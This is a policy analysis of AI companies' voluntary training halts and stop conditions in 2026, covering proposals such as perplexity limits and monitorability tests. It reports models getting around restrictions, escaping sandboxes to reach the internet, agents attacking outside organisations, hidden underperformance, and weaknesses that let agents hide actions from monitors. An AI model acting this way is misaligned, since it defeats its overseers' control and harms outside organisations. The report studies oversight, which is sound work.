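xAI's current policy illustrates how much can change between a rule and a company's version of it. xAI copied the Code's central sentence about proceeding only if the risks are acceptable almost word for word. Where the Code then lists what signatories *will* do, xAI lists what it *may* do: limit some features to trusted users, add controls for certain customers, or repeat the assessment. Withholding or recalling the model is not on xAI's list. Its signature still commits it to the Code's version, so the softer wording may have little effect in Europe, but it is the only version that readers of xAI's policy will see.

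The latest American agreement has no legal force. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor could help establish whether a company follows its own framework, but those provisions do not oblige the company to adopt a stricter one.

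## The halts and delays of 2026

Few of the companies' written promises to stop are strong, but in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta stopped some of their work over safety or security concerns. Each company made the decision itself, and no outside body is known to have ordered a halt or had a vote on ending one. The executives who spoke publicly for particular decisions were Amodei at Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta.

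| Halt | What stopped | What went on | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model, disclosed 20 July | All internal use of the model | Training and testing to fix it | Unknown; access returned several weeks before the disclosure |
| OpenAI's RL pause, disclosed 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller runs, evaluations, customer products | Two weeks |
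| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | The start of the run | The same work | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic's August halt, disclosed 31 August | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Unknown | Several weeks |
| Meta's delay of a Muse model, mentioned 15 September | The launch | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Attacks on its own defences by AI agents | At most 11 days, ending 1 October |
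| GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | The public release planned for October | Unknown | No new date known |
| Anthropic's next model, announced 30 November | The start of pre-training | Other research; updates to existing models had come out on 9 November | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic's waiting rule | Use of a new frontier model in research on more capable successors | The same research with older models; safety and security work | 14 days per model |
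| Anthropic's release hold | General release of some new frontier models | Updates to its Mythos and Fable models, at least until 9 November | Until its safeguards against misuse improve |

### OpenAI's long-running model

Around May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model repeatedly got around restrictions that had stopped earlier models. OpenAI then paused internal access, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

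OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour, so a stop condition based on those tests would not have required a halt. OpenAI noticed the problem because it had limited the model's use and was monitoring it.

Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and gave users a better view of what it was doing. It also added a monitor that reviews whole sessions, whereas earlier controls had checked single actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user. The user, who has an interest in finishing the work, then decides whether the alarm was false and the session can continue.

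OpenAI tested the new safeguards on a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be low in severity. It published neither the number of tasks nor the catch rate, and it acknowledged that a model does not always misbehave the same way twice, so this is fairly rough evidence for a decision to restart.

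*OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, a commentary on LessWrong, credits the company with doing the right thing, "whether or not they had any practical choice". It doubts that better memory for instructions solves the main problem, which is that the model put its goal ahead of what people told it to do.

### OpenAI's August pauses

In response to its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI first paused any frontier-model work on its research computers that could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It later opened a more limited route for running code and assessed each workload before allowing it to resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

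The two-week RL pause gave OpenAI time to strengthen and attack its own research environments and to extend its monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold for longer, saying on 18 August that it wanted to use smaller runs to study the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment". It started the large run ten days later. It had not said how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders can't judge whether it had gathered enough by then.

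It is harder to say whether a published condition called for these pauses. OpenAI said it tightened its safeguards because of the Hugging Face attack and, "separately", because of the abilities of Astra, which it later designated Critical. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) also connects the halt to both. The Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards while a Critical model is in development, so it could have justified holding back the large run.

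Astra's possible Critical rating is a less likely reason for the two-week pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates OpenAI's first halt to July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 6 August that Astra might be Critical. If Condon means the RL pause, Astra's test results can't have started it, but he may mean the earlier limits on running code and using tools. Either way, the framework was a poor source of restart terms, because OpenAI was rewriting it while the large run was on hold, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

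### Anthropic's August halt and Meta's delay

Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests.

Halting the evaluations reduced the chance of another accident but also removed an outside check on how dangerous the models were. Under a rule like OpenAI's, which applies only when tests show that a model has reached a threshold, a company that stops testing for safety reasons also postpones the result that might require it to stop training.

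Much less is public about Meta's delay. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg cited it on 15 September while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown. Meta's framework might have required the delay if the model had reached one of the framework's risk levels without adequate safeguards, but Meta is not known to have found that it had.

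### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September a model in one of OpenAI's training runs got past restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and later extended the halt to all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

Press accounts gave different reasons for the pause. Condon wrote that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. In its own report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI attributed the pause to the events of 20 September. It wrote that its safety case, the argument that the training was safe, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", which had proved false. OpenAI's account is more specific and probably better explains why it stopped, though the government incidents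 may have affected when it told the public.

OpenAI's August rule already covered part of this situation. It requires staff to pause an activity unless they can dismiss a security alarm within 30 minutes, and it seems clearly to apply when a model reaches the internet from a closed environment. But the automatic shutdown OpenAI had counted on did not happen, and staff were unsure whether to end the run. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

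If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, OpenAI followed it at least two hours late. This was the year's best test of a stop condition, because the rule was recent, exact and public, and its trigger occurred within five weeks. It also suggests that even a well-worded condition can fail if staff are unsure whether it applies. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the delay.

OpenAI could end the wider pause only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own defences again. It also decided never to resume training the model that had caused the incident, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour.

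The pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It did not announce this until 23 October, so for 22 days the public had no way of knowing that training had restarted. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days, which counts from the incident. The halt to other work came later, and lasted six days if it began only when OpenAI announced it on 25 September.

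To meet the second condition, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the agents as its strongest models, so some of the most capable models presumably kept running with tools during the pause, which was at least one exception to the "all" in the announcement. This was probably sensible, since weaker models would have tested the environments less thoroughly.

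The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it restarted. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out routes that take more effort, and the model involved in September had been persistent.

No outsider is known to have checked that OpenAI had met its two conditions. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year, which had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI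 resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The review covered a period before the September repairs, so it does not show that they failed.

Three days after OpenAI announced the pause, news broke that it had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safeguards for Critical cyber models are supposed to contain harmful actions that models take on their own, so a failure of this kind could have blocked the release under its published rules, though the company is not known to have given that as the reason.

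### Anthropic's delay without an incident

Anthropic is the only company that said no incident prompted its decision. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei wrote that the company had had no safety or security incident and no credible concern about one, and that it was acting in advance. If that is accurate, the delay is the best evidence from 2026 that a developer will stop before something goes wrong.

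Anthropic wanted time to protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and began to replace outside software with its own. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei considered that number typical of what AI-assisted searches were finding across the industry. Still, thousands of newly discovered weaknesses are evidence of danger and give a company a strong reason to wait, even if nobody has exploited any of them.

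Outsiders cannot check the delay directly because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. The company gave only the months in which it had planned to start and now expects to start. Given its stated minimum of six weeks, the gap could be anywhere from 42 to 91 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, makes this objection but also identifies the best outside evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

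The same disclosure weakens the idea that Anthropic was making a new sacrifice when it announced the delay on 30 November. Anthropic had already told investors about the delay as a business risk, and it presented the decision as an act of responsibility eleven days after its shares began trading. Its stated reason could still be true, since a delay can be both costly and good publicity.

The delay will end when Anthropic is satisfied with its progress, and it will last longer than six weeks if that has not happened by January. Anthropic has not published the level of security or alignment it expects to reach. Its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the delay, because the company has not claimed that any scenario in Appendix A applies. Anthropic could have started pre-training in November without breaking a published promise.

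### The 14-day wait and the hold on releases

Unlike the delay, the 14-day wait applies to future models. Once Anthropic has cleared a new model for internal use, staff may use it during the wait for work on security, alignment and safety. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reactor, because the wait gives people time to study a model before it helps build the next one. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait.

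The wait sets research back by less than its full length, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make their work 20 percent faster, two weeks without it would set them back a little over two days. If it would double their speed, they would lose a week. The rule therefore delays research most when a new model is a big improvement, which is also when people would most need time to study it.

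Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which projects count as safety work. Tech Trenches points out that the line between safety work and other work is easy to blur, and that Anthropic has not promised to publish a log of who used the model and for what. Under the five questions, the rule does well on what must stop and for how long, but badly on whether anyone outside Anthropic can tell whether it is being followed.

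The hold on releases is the least clearly described of Anthropic's measures. Scripps News reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, but Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reported that it had postponed "some model launches" because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough. Entrepreneur's narrower account is more likely, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

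Earlier in the year, the company had similarly held back its first Mythos-class model from February to June. In *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei put the period at four months. Withholding a release protects the public only if the company can also control the restricted version, and according to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to that model on the day Anthropic announced it in April.

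Withholding releases may not make the world safer. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that delay might be the best strategy against catastrophic misuse if the gap between internal and public models gives defenders a large advantage. Delay would require discipline and cost a lot of money, and it could make things worse if the company later released much stronger models all at once. Anthropic's partner programme for Mythos Preview fits the case for delay fairly well, because defenders could use the model before the public did. A model that only Anthropic's own staff can use would not help other defenders in the same way.

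### Did published conditions require the halts?

| Halt | Reason given | What had to happen before a restart | Did a published condition require it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | It got around restrictions | New safeguards, tested on past failures | No | *Acted on without a prior condition* |
| OpenAI's two-week RL pause | Hugging Face attack | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | Probably not | *Acted on without a prior condition* |
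| OpenAI's largest run | Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities | Checked safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Perhaps, the rule on safeguards for Critical models | *Impossible to tell* |
| Anthropic's August halt | Better alignment and security | Unknown | None known | *Acted on without a prior condition* |
| Meta's Muse delay | Safety and security concerns | Unknown | Unknown | *Impossible to tell* |
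| OpenAI's September run | It got past internet restrictions | Nothing; OpenAI abandoned the model | Probably, the 30-minute rule | *Met and acted on*, but late |
| OpenAI's wider September pause | A gap in its controls | Confirmation that it had closed the gap, and further attacks on its defences | Perhaps, the rule on safeguards for Critical models | *Impossible to tell* |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | Unknown | Perhaps, the same rule | *Impossible to tell* |
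| Anthropic's pre-training delay | Better security and alignment, no incident | Anthropic's own satisfaction with its progress | No | *Acted on without a prior condition* |
| Anthropic's release hold | Weak safeguards against misuse | Better safeguards | None that it cited | *Acted on without a prior condition* |

The table omits the 14-day wait because the condition is new and Anthropic has not yet announced a model to which it applied.

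The wider September pause is the hardest to classify. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards while the company develops a Critical model, and OpenAI had just found that one of its safeguards didn't work. But it did not publicly say that the model in the affected run was Critical or that the framework required it to stop. It may have been applying the framework without saying so, or it may have paused as an ordinary engineering precaution.

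Most published conditions would not have covered what happened in 2026. METR defines companies' conditions for halting development as commitments to stop if worrying capabilities emerge before the right safeguards exist. Several of the 2026 halts instead came after a model ignored an instruction or left an environment meant to contain it. A capability test might rate such a model as no more dangerous than its predecessor. A condition written for these events would be much simpler. It could require a developer whose model reaches an outside system without permission to stop all of that model's tool use until someone else has checked the repair. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a step in this direction, but it covers only the activity that set off the alarm.

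### What the halts cost

None of the companies has published a dollar figure for the cost of its halts or delays. OpenAI reported that the August measures required substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research, according to Help Net Security. Amodei wrote that delays in launching models inside and outside Anthropic had been "costly", as Scripps News reported, and that the company had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos.

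He also called six weeks "very substantial" in a race in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half the lead. The actual loss could be smaller, because the company can keep improving its existing models through post-training while the new one is on hold, and staff moved to security work may find problems that would have caused delays later.

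Anthropic's share price is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches notes that an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy. Investors could also have read about the delay in the prospectus a month earlier.

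### Whether the halts make a binding pledge unnecessary

The halts are evidence that developers will stop some work when no rule clearly obliges them to. OpenAI paused training twice in three months while its rivals were free to continue, and it withdrew its long-running model before any public outcry. Anthropic's delay did not follow a public incident, and Meta held back a model although Zuckerberg did not favour a general slowdown. The critics' claim that companies stop only after public embarrassment fits the Hugging Face attack much better than the other cases.

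Voluntary halts also have an advantage over pledges because developers can use them to respond to dangers nobody foresaw. OpenAI concluded from its long-running model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers need close monitoring and the ability to pause. A binding pledge from 2023 would probably not have mentioned a model that kept looking for ways around its restrictions.

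OpenAI described pauses as a normal part of development, in which a company tries a model, finds a fault, fixes it and carries on. In September it said it expected to "hit pause" again, Condon reported. That approach is reasonable for faults that a company can repair in a few weeks. A stop condition is meant for a harder situation, in which the company does not know how to make the model safe and might have to wait a year. None of the halts tested how a company would act in that situation. Training pauses lasted about two weeks or less, except for Anthropic's pause of its riskier environments, and the longest known halt was the four months in which Anthropic withheld a finished model that some partners were already using.

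The public record also includes only the halts that companies disclosed or journalists discovered, and it does not list the occasions when managers considered stopping and went on. Companies also cannot halt over incidents they have not noticed. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which it had found in a review that began after the Hugging Face attack. The small number of known halts is therefore weak evidence of how often companies should have stopped. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could help fill these gaps, but Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not given them the full employee-like access they promised.

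How much good a lone halt can do depends partly on whether rivals are free to continue. If a company with a 13-week lead delays its next model by six weeks, the industry's best model arrives six weeks later. If its lead is only four weeks, a rival gets there first and the industry is delayed by only four weeks. A company that is not ahead doesn't slow the frontier by delaying, although it may still make its own model safer. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was postponing its next pre-training run.

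The halts show that a developer may accept a delay of a few weeks when it expects to remain competitive afterwards, but not that companies could do without a binding rule. Anthropic's 2023 pledge was meant for a delay that might make a company lose its competitive position, and Anthropic withdrew it nine months before announcing a six-week delay.

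## What company leaders say would make them stop, and the limits proposed in November 2026

The heads of AI companies have sometimes discussed, usually in a sentence or two, when a company might have to stop for a long time. No halt in 2026 tested that situation. The trigger may be a belief that AI is too dangerous, something a model does, the conduct of rivals, or a government order. In November 2026 OpenAI tried to replace such remarks with a measurable number, and Amodei proposed a law that would let regulators order a halt.

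### When a leader's beliefs change

In the second part of his essay on pacing, published in November 2026, Amodei made one of the broadest promises to stop. He rejected a general pause, partly because he believes AI can be built safely, and added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise has no exit clause and, unlike the commitments in Anthropic's current policy, doesn't depend on what rivals do.

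It is also nearly impossible to test, because "we" could mean Amodei, the board or most of the staff, and he didn't describe the evidence that would change their minds. "Possible" is a weak condition, since a person can think that safe AI is possible but unlikely. Anthropic's old pledge required the company to act if it could not show that a model was below a threshold. This sentence lets the company continue while it is unsure, and requires it to stop only once it is convinced that the problem has no solution.

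Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would notice if he were wrong and then stop. He would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone took part. That is a fair request, because a universal pause would remove Amodei's first objection, that authoritarian states might get ahead, and leave only his confidence in safety and his hopes for the technology as reasons against pausing.

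Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* considered the same possibility in March 2023, describing a pessimistic scenario in which safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. Anthropic's role would be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous systems. This is clearer about what the public would hear than Amodei's sentence is, but less clear about whether Anthropic would halt its own work. Anthropic also warned that the worst scenarios might look like good ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, the belief that would trigger Amodei's promise may form too late to be useful.

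In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders treated stopping as something the whole world would have to do. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping "would require something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. By November 2025, OpenAI's position was that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. Das (2025) reported in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* that the company wanted safety research to inform global decisions, such as whether to slow development.

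A year later, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" if building it meant that people lost control of what happens to them. They called this a commitment that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make. It is stronger than anything in the 2023 post, but a company that believes it is keeping control will never conclude that the commitment applies. Nobody at OpenAI has described what surrendering control would look like as it happened.

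### When a model misbehaves

Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave a more concrete trigger in a December 2025 interview with Bloomberg, saying that Microsoft would not continue developing a system that had the potential to run away from people. This matches his company's policy better than most such remarks do. Microsoft's framework, revised two months later, contains the plainest promise to pause of any large developer's. But Microsoft has not yet set a threshold for loss of control, the danger Suleyman described.

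By 30 July 2026, Altman had called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That was more than two weeks before OpenAI announced its two-week pause, and a week before it concluded that Astra might be Critical. He later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to harden itself against new capabilities. This reason to slow down would apply even if every model behaved perfectly, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for it.

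Zuckerberg's remarks concern release more than training. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta would not open-source a model if its abilities became qualitatively different and publishing it seemed irresponsible. Meta could keep that promise and still continue training. In September 2026, he cited the delayed Muse model to argue that the industry did not need a general slowdown, which suggests that he wants each company to judge its own models.

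Two members of the US Congress proposed blunter tests that month. Senator Chris Van Hollen wrote that OpenAI should withdraw Astra from public use if it could not guarantee the model's safety and monitor it effectively. Representative Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents, "now and in the future". The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) quotes both. No developer could honestly guarantee safety, so Van Hollen's condition would probably take every frontier model off the market. Lieu's condition is more useful because a company could demonstrate a shutdown in front of witnesses, at least for the models it has now.

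### When rivals agree to stop

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has come closest to endorsing a joint pause. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause, to let regulation and society catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. "I think so," he replied, adding that he had always dreamed of developers collaborating scientifically as AGI came near. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright.

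Hassabis was answering a hypothetical question, and his answer would apply only if every company were willing to pause. He also spoke of advocating a pause, which is less than promising to join one. The safety framework that Google DeepMind published three months later contains no promise to pause, and it lets the company relax some safeguards when rivals have similar models that are poorly protected. Under both his answer and the framework, the company's caution could depend on what its rivals do.

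Musk supported a joint pause before any of the others did. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He announced xAI that July, before the six months were over. He broke no promise, because the letter asked everyone to stop and nobody did, but his case illustrates how easy it is to support a pause that others are unlikely to join. xAI's current framework allows the company to shut down a running system but doesn't require it to.

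Altman and Brockman wrote in November that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. They gave its September pause as an example of a decision that put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A company whose condition for stopping depends on its rivals needs a way to see what they are doing. So far, companies mostly learn this from each other's announcements, and OpenAI took 22 days to announce that its pause had ended.

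### When a government orders it

Companies must obey lawful orders whether or not their leaders promise to, so when leaders talk about government, they are mainly asking for powers that don't yet exist. The letter Musk signed called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree on a pause. In its 2023 post, OpenAI suggested an international authority that could inspect the most advanced projects, and a shared limit on how fast capabilities grow each year. Amodei's 2026 proposals are much more detailed.

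An order has obvious advantages over the other triggers, as the five questions make plain.

| Trigger | Can outsiders observe it? | Who decides? | What must stop? | What releases the developer? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A belief about risk | No | The leader or the company | Unclear | A change of mind, or not forming the belief | Embarrassment, if anyone can establish it |
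| A model's behaviour | Only if the company discloses it | The company | Usually one model or its release | The company's own satisfaction with the repair | Nothing, unless the company also put the rule in a framework that the law covers |
| Rivals' conduct | Public pauses, but not secret training | Each company for itself | Frontier training, as far as anyone has specified | One rival that refuses or cheats | The rivals start again |
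| A government order | Yes, if the government publishes it | A regulator or court | Whatever the order names | The regulator or a court | Legal penalties |

The last row assumes a competent regulator with the power to act, which the EU has and the United States so far lacks.

### How perplexity works

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity and commit not to cross them until they have better ways of monitoring their models. This trigger for stopping would not depend on anyone's beliefs.

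A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it gives every possible next token a probability. Testers show it a text it has not seen, record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, multiply these together and take a root to get a kind of average. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

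Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The product is 1/512, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 512, or about 4.76. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.76 equally likely tokens. A better model gives the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The product is 1/64 and the perplexity is about 2.83. A lower score means a better model, so if the industry had set a limit at 3, the second model would have crossed it.

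OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the quantity that training reduces. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning, its figures convert as follows.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
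| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

The score differences look small. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 0.08 apart, and 0.76 is 0.06 below the top of Pachocki's window. He wrote that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and that he doesn't know what will appear in the next window or whether anyone is testing for it.

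This ignorance is the main argument for the proposal. A capability threshold, such as OpenAI's Critical level, covers only dangers that someone identified in advance, while a limit on perplexity doesn't require anyone to guess the dangers. Developers also measure perplexity continuously during pre-training, so they could stop a run at the limit before they had a finished model. Pachocki expects AI to speed up the research behind pre-training, perhaps causing an "avalanche" of advances as soon as 2027. The limit would apply whether people or AI made those advances.

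### Whose text, and whose tokens

Two laboratories can't yet compare their scores directly, because the score depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose the four tokens in the example spell a line of code 12 characters long, and the better model gives the whole line a probability of 1/64. If another laboratory's model gives the line the same probability but splits it into three tokens, it scores 4 and stays on the safe side of the limit. If it splits the line into six tokens, the same probability gives a score of 2.

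Suleyman has recommended a fairly simple fix, in which testers divide by the length of the text in bytes instead of the number of tokens. A probability of 1/64 corresponds to six bits of information, so over 12 bytes the model uses half a bit per byte, however the line is split into tokens.

The choice of text is harder to fix. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of their training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A rival's models, if trained on different code, would probably score worse for that reason alone. Pachocki concedes that predicting code was a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on.

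A developer close to the limit could exploit this by leaving some code out of its training data, which would lower its model's test score more than the model's abilities elsewhere. Leaked test text would have the opposite effect, because a model that had memorised it would seem better than it is. An outside body could reduce both problems by keeping several secret texts of different kinds, though it would need access to every company's unreleased models.

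In one direct comparison, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokens, and scored 0.819, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Suleyman called access to the test text a special case. The test is good evidence that companies can make such comparisons when they want to, but Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders and business partners, so other rivals may be less willing to swap test material.

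### What the score leaves out

Perplexity measures pre-training, and much recent progress came later in development. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same on OpenAI's graph, although they are nearly three years apart. In between, OpenAI taught its models to reason step by step and to work as agents. If the industry had relied on a perplexity limit in 2023, it would have had almost no reason to slow down before late 2025.

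Pachocki acknowledges this weakness. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity, so he and OpenAI want to use the score alongside other evaluations. They haven't specified which ones, and these evaluations would bring back the problems that perplexity is supposed to avoid, including tests that go out of date and models that recognise when they are being tested.

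Models also can't go below a certain floor, because some text is unpredictable, and nobody knows where that floor is. If it is 0.65, moving from 0.70 to 0.68 is 40 percent of the remaining progress. If it is 0.40, the same step is 7 percent. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to correspond to large leaps in intelligence. If that is right, equally spaced limits would allow larger and larger leaps as models approach the floor.

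The link between the score and particular abilities is also weaker than it appears on the graph. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small and that it may not have corrected for a change in its tokens after GPT-4. He also questions whether the better score caused the breakthrough in mathematics, since nearly everything about the models was improving at once. Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

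Even so, several people who track AI progress welcomed the publication. Cotra called perplexity a natural measure to set limits around. Another METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, thought it much better than computing power, because much recent progress comes from using computers more efficiently. Unlike a cap on computing power, a perplexity limit accounts for those gains, at least in pre-training.

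### Monitorability as the condition for going on

In their proposal of 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Pachocki's example of a milestone was a successor to the monitors that now read a model's chain of thought.

In a hypothetical example, developers agree on a first limit of 0.70. A company whose model reaches it must stop pre-training until outside testers have planted 100 cases of hidden misbehaviour and the company's monitors have caught at least 95. If the monitors catch only 60, the company can work on them for as long as it likes but can't train a better predictor.

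OpenAI's published results suggest that such a rule could already restrict training. Its monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's hidden underperformance but little of Astra's, so under the hypothetical rule OpenAI could have trained past the limit after Sol but not after Astra. The company hasn't proposed a pass mark. A milestone like "a successor to chain-of-thought monitors" is a poor substitute, because two laboratories could easily disagree about whether such a successor exists.

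Passing the test at the limit would not show that monitoring works beyond it. Even if the monitors worked on a model at 0.70, the next model, at 0.68, might be better at hiding from them. Pachocki expects the main methods of checking alignment to degrade further. He wants successive limits, which would help if the steps were small enough that a single monitoring failure was unlikely to be a disaster, but nobody knows yet how small that is.

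OpenAI has not promised to observe a limit alone. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) prints in full, Altman called a limit "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. He expects monitorability and alignment to hold back progress first, after which society will have to decide how much smarter than people it wants AI to become. A limit could remain even if the technical problems were solved, because OpenAI thinks something vastly beyond human understanding may be beyond control even when perfectly aligned.

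### What Amodei means by pacing

Amodei had started the autumn's debate on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents in the Hugging Face attack had cooperated to attack targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

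He said pacing means that companies take enough time to align and protect their models and let outsiders confirm that they have done so, and that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Studying them would have been like investigating human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

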